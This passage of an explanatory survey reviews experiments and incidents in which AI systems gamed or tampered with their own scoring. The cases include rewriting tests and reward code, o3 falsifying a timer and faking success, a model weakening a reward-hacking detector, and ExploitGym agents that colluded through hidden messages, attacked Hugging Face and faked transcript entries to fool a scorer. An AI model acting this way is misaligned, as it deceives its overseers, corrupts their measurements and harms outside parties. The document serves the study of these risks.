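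Restricting what a model can access reduces cheating more dependably. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance somewhat. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, which was the Claude models' main way of cheating, but left other methods open. In Thaman's benchmark, measures such as removing the file of grading data cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing task success. This implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

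Training also affects how often models exploit proxies. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of V3's runs and 13.9% of R1-Zero's. The exploit rate can therefore differ substantially without a larger network or more pretraining. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

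These influences can hide an increase in a model's ability to cheat. Suppose an older model notices an exploit in 20% of tasks and uses half of those it notices, so it cheats in 10% of tasks. A newer model notices an exploit in 80% of tasks but has learned to use only one in twenty, so it cheats in 4%. If a badly worded instruction led the newer model to use half of the exploits it notices, as the older one does, it would cheat in 40% of tasks.

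The detected rate of cheating can also fall while the true rate stays the same. Zhong and colleagues gave language models transcripts of successful cheating and asked them to detect it. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. The monitors sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older software. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

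### When skill makes cheating unnecessary

In the earlier cost model, an agent that does its job well has little to gain by tampering, and some measurements of cheating fit this. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much worse coding agents did on hidden tests than on tests they could see. Nearly all did very well on the visible tests. The gap was large for weaker models and shrank as general capability rose, though even the strongest models had one. Part of the gap may come from code that was not meant to cheat but is too narrow, so it is a less direct measure of cheating than a pass on an impossible task.

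*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games with exploits that researchers could detect automatically. In most cases, the models cheated more as the games got harder. Thaman likewise found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

ImpossibleBench gave the opposite result, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The two results may be compatible. Greater skill can't make an impossible task solvable, and a model may have to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it. Greater capability could therefore reduce cheating on tasks that become easy and increase it on tasks the model still can't solve.

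### Varying only capability

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers have to train systems of different sizes in the same way on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues did this with small networks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models. The researchers trained models from three families, including Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that a program passed, and the test software had three holes. One let a program pass by returning an object that compared as equal to any answer. The researchers didn't tell the models about the holes, and they checked the programs separately with a complete set of tests.

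The smallest model ended with a hack rate of 0.08, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.45 to 0.50. The 14-billion-parameter model's rate approached 0.65 late in training. The share of its programs that passed the complete tests rose to 0.49 and then fell to 0.12, while the share that passed the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. The way the model treated the hack also changed. In one example, it solved a sorting problem legitimately at step 20, then used the false equality at step 40, apparently treating it as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

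This is the most direct evidence here that larger language models exploit a flawed proxy more often under the same training. But that training rewarded every successful exploit and nothing discouraged exploits, whereas commercial developers usually try to discourage cheating. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that later training can change the exploit rate by at least as much as model size did.

Beigi and colleagues also switched some models to the complete tests partway through training. Cheating fell, but when questioned, the models could still identify what the flawed tests would accept and how to exploit them. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, cheating quickly returned.

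None of these studies compared models of different sizes that had received the same training against exploits, so they do not show whether greater capability would still increase cheating in models whose developers had tried to prevent it.

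## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems altered how they were scored

Many of the exploits counted so far left the scoring process alone. For example, when an agent stops a car on a ramp to raise the average speed, the speed is measured correctly but is not what the designers wanted to improve. In a smaller set of experiments and incidents, the system changed the process that scored it, or tried to, which is closer to sensor tampering. How much each case reveals depends on which part of the process the system targeted, whether its training had encouraged this, and how often it had the same opportunity and did not take it.

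### From flattery to reward tampering

In their 2024 experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small kinds of cheating lead to serious ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly blatant cheating. Early on, a model could earn reward by repeating a user's political opinions back to them. Later, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished.

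The researchers then gave the models a task kept out of training, in which a model could see and edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward. Editing this code, like switching the settings for rocks and diamonds, tampers with the reward program rather than its inputs. No earlier task had rewarded a model for doing this.

A model that had gone through the whole curriculum overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A control model trained only to be helpful never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, so the curriculum probably raised the rate at least thirtyfold. Turner's later summary gives a lower count, 8 in 33,000. He may have counted only the cases with a cover-up, of which there were seven.

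Denison and colleagues also retrained models not to cheat on the early tasks, which made reward tampering rarer, and tried adding harmlessness training. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, neither measure eliminated the tampering.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this experiment, and both are accurate. One is that reward tampering can emerge in a model that nobody trained to do it, and can survive the obvious remedies. This counts against the hope that tampering appears only where training directly rewards it. Turner's lesson is that a model with its reward code in plain view almost never touched it, which is evidence against the idea that a model will tamper as soon as it can.

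The low rate is less reassuring if training continues. Denison and colleagues measured tampering on the held-out task but did not reinforce it. At one in 730, tampering would occur about 137 times in 100,000 training episodes, often enough for training to reinforce it.

Denison and colleagues had built their tasks to be gameable. Another Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training runs. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The cheats interfered with the testing process, for instance by making failed tests report success. The model learned to use them and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) cites the study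 as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment.

The cheating is weak evidence on whether tampering arises unprompted, because both the documents and the reward pushed the model towards it. A follow-up test is more informative. When the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of runs, although its training had not rewarded it for this. Such detectors are among the instruments developers use to judge a model.

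### Models with write access to their tests

Wu and Tang tested how much difference it makes whether models can increase their reward by tampering during training. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. In one condition, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody prompted it to; in the other, it couldn't. After training, Wu and Tang gave every model write access to this function and measured how often it cheated by rewriting it.

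| Model | Cheating rate if trained with write access | Cheating rate if trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% |

The test function is the sensor in this experiment because it marks a program's behaviour as a pass or a fail. Both models rarely tampered with it after ordinary training, but did so on most problems after training that rewarded tampering. Tampering also made them worse at the real task. When the tests were locked again, the Phi-4-mini trained with access to them solved 1.2% of the problems, while the copy trained without access solved 15.2%.

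The models settled on cheating after about 25 training steps. In roughly the first ten, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked their programs, and the programs failed. This may have been more like a programmer writing extra tests than an attempt to cheat. For about the next fifteen steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and usually failed. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but this time the new tests checked nothing. Wu and Tang saw this pattern with five different random seeds for each model.

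The rewards help explain why Phi-4-mini returned to tampering. A rewritten test earned 3.5 points in total, the same as a correct solution. If Phi-4-mini could solve about 15% of the problems and all its programs compiled, honest work would earn on average 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95 points. In the cost model, this corresponds to a low honest reward *r*.

Wu and Tang tested this explanation by changing how much reward the models could get from solving problems honestly. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never returned to tampering, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did return. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to rewriting tests.

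This is good evidence that the reward for honest work affects whether training produces tampering. It is weaker evidence that Phi-4-mini chose honest work on the easier problems, because it may never have found the kind of rewrite that succeeds.

Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also cheated after training with write access, on 79.0% and 75.2% of problems respectively. Both had already been through reinforcement learning elsewhere. Wu and Tang also tried to prevent tampering by reducing the reward when a model's internal activity resembled its representation of taking a shortcut. With the best version of this penalty, Phi-4-mini still cheated 24.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 15.1%.

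These models are all small, and Wu and Tang don't present the setup as typical of real coding systems. They acknowledge that removing write access is generally simpler than changing how a model learns.

### A falsified timer

OpenAI's o3 interfered with the measurement of its own program's speed in a test run by METR. METR asked it to write fast code for a graphics processor and scored the result partly on its running time. In one run, o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the software needed to time it properly, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

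The timer is a sensor that should measure how long the work takes, and after o3 changed it, its reading was no longer accurate. Copying the answer would instead have counted as specification gaming if the timer had still worked. Six of the 24 runs on this task involved a falsified timer or a copied answer. On a different task, o3 replaced the scoring program with a stand-in that always reported success.

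o3 consistently disavowed the timer plan when METR asked about it, so not knowing what the user wanted doesn't explain this behavior.

METR didn't train o3 to do any of this, and o3 got no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR therefore takes the behaviour as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training, on tasks that probably resembled these. This is plausible, but METR inferred it without having observed o3's training. The few successful hacks that OpenAI observed in o3's training may have been enough to teach it to cheat, or o3 may have generalised from milder habits, as Denison's models did.

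METR could have missed some cheating in the 18 runs without a recorded cheat, and in others o3 may not have come up with the idea, so these runs should not be counted as 18 refusals. The count of attempts is also imperfect. In many runs on another task, o3 wrote code to read answers that were not actually there. METR counted these as reward hacking, although they could not have changed the score.

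o3 also described its methods openly in the code it submitted. A patient tamperer of the kind discussed under delayed tampering would have had good reason not to. So o3 doesn't seem to have been weighing the risk of discovery, at least in these runs.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did consider the risk of discovery, though mainly by an automated scorer. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a *flag*, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for roughly 30% to 40% of the programs.

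METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face.

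Breaking into Hugging Face didn't alter any agent's score. Most of the agents seem to have hoped to learn how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and it believes the two motives were often hard to separate.

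The agents wanted to understand the scorer so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because they expected a second model to read their transcripts and check that they had used the specified flaw. They therefore looked for ways to interfere with several parts of the process:

| Part of the process | What the agents attempted | How far they got by 13 July |
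|---|---|---|
| The target program | Replace it with a version they could break into | Built replacements, but METR never saw one put into use |
| The transcript | Make it show actions they had not taken | Succeeded in small tests |
| The scorer | Learn how it ran and interfere with it | Learned the start of the command that ran it |

As far as METR could establish, nobody was checking the transcripts. OpenAI had not set up a second model to read them, so an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting the calculated flag. The agents spent days trying to falsify the readings of a sensor that didn't exist. An agent's incentive to tamper depends on how it believes its success is measured, and capable agents can be wrong about that.

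METR found clear evidence of falsified actions in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these, the agents were obviously testing the method. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript showed a different word. Thorough falsification would be harder to detect, though METR would have expected to see some intermediate cases if agents had done it. Many runs stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably before the agents could submit their work, so nobody knows whether their plans would have changed a score.

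How training contributed to this is also unknown, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave that question out of the investigation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had been instructed to use only the specified flaw, and agents often acknowledged that they were acting outside the task. One researcher told METR that training had taught agents to cooperate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from each other so readily.

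Agents that knew about the attack usually joined it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. But most of these agents had been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so they were not typical. At most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the discussion. The others may have had tasks they could solve or never found the board.

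METR describes two agents that held back for different reasons. One saw another agent uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. The other considered a way to interfere with the scoring step and made the comparison described in the cost model. It estimated that interfering would help in less than 5% of cases but might spoil its submission in more than 20%, so it dropped the plan.

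The agents wanted falsified passes for each other as well as for themselves, so their motives don't fit a simple picture of each one maximising its own score. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One of them reasoned that its own chances of passing were probably close to zero already, in which case it had little to lose. But agents also shared tools and discoveries that could help only other agents, and often wrote that they wanted to help the group.

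The percentages may be unreliable because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records, which were too long for people to read. METR caught several errors, found that the model often took the agents' side, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The messages and falsified actions that researchers inspected themselves are stronger evidence than the counts of what agents wanted.

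### How good the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* grades some of the earlier experiments. Three of its authors judged whether each study measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to other settings. They marked each answer with the equivalent of "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient".

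The review assessed two studies of reward hacking. Denison's study received "caution" on all three questions. A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, which reports specification gaming in reasoning models, received one "reasonable" and two "cautions". The review concludes that reward hacking is "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean the behaviour is improbable. The review's main doubt is whether models would hack rewards without a special curriculum or particular prompts.

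Under the review's rules, a property can rise to "highly plausible" only if at least one study gets mostly "reasonable" marks. Ten more experiments of the same quality as Denison's therefore wouldn't change the label, even if all of them found tampering. The rule makes sense if the experiments share a flaw, such as an artificial setting, but it doesn't account for the support that experiments with *different* flaws can give each other.

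The reviewers searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they did not assess MacDiarmid's study, Wu and Tang's experiment or the Hugging Face incident. The incident partly answers their doubt about artificial conditions, because nobody set it up to see whether agents would tamper. But it was still a test, with many impossible tasks and with GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, and they point out that striking results attract more attention than null results. The same bias affects incidents, since agents that leave their scorer alone rarely get long reports.

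### What a refusal would prove

A single capable system that knew a safe way to gain by tampering, but chose not to use it, would refute the claim that every capable agent tampers. None of these cases is a clear example.

Denison's model left its reward alone in more than 32,700 trials, but it may not have noticed the opportunity to tamper in all of them. If it noticed every time, it left the reward alone 729 times out of 730. If it noticed in only one of every 500 trials, it tampered about 70% of the times it noticed. The overall rate of tampering is about the same in both cases, but in the second the model would be far more likely to tamper once it noticed the opportunity.

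An agent may also refuse to tamper because it fears failing or being caught. The ExploitGym agent that dropped its plan to interfere with the scoring step is unusually informative because METR could read its reasons. A pure reward maximiser would have had the same reasons, so this refusal is not a counterexample. The agent that avoided the malicious uploads is closer to one, because it objected to the action itself rather than to the risk of failing or being caught. But joining the attack might not have raised its score, and METR gives only a short paraphrase of its reasoning.

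A better experiment would tell a model that a way to tamper exists and works, and that nobody is watching. It would also check that the model has the necessary skill, perhaps by training a second copy to tamper. Wu and Tang's experiment includes this check of skill. The copies trained with access show that such models can rewrite a test, but the copies trained without it may not have considered doing so. Informing the model is harder, because it may not believe what researchers tell it. Versions of o3 sometimes dismissed a warning about human review as a bluff, and a model could also disbelieve a promise that nobody is watching.

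If a model clearly refuses to tamper, someone who believes that tampering is inevitable could reply that the model was not intelligent enough. The claim doesn't specify a level of intelligence, so no test of an existing system can rule out this reply. The proof about the realistic chess agent doesn't have this weakness, because that agent already plans perfectly.

In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked rewards less often. This makes the reply less convincing but doesn't settle the matter, because differences in later training may explain the drop.

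Whether trained systems are likely to tamper is a separate question, and for that question even a low rate per trial can matter. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools and tests. Later versions inherit these changes, so one corrupted test can distort every score that follows. If one revision in 730 corrupted the scoring and nobody reversed it, an agent would have about a 50% chance of relying on a corrupted score after 500 revisions.

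These cases also come entirely from software. A coding agent can often change a test with a few lines of text, whereas a robot would have to reach its camera and cover it with tape, which a passer-by could see. Rates of tampering in coding tests may therefore overstate how readily a robot would tamper with a physical sensor. The closest example to a covered lens is still the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object, and it learned to do this without any concept of a camera.
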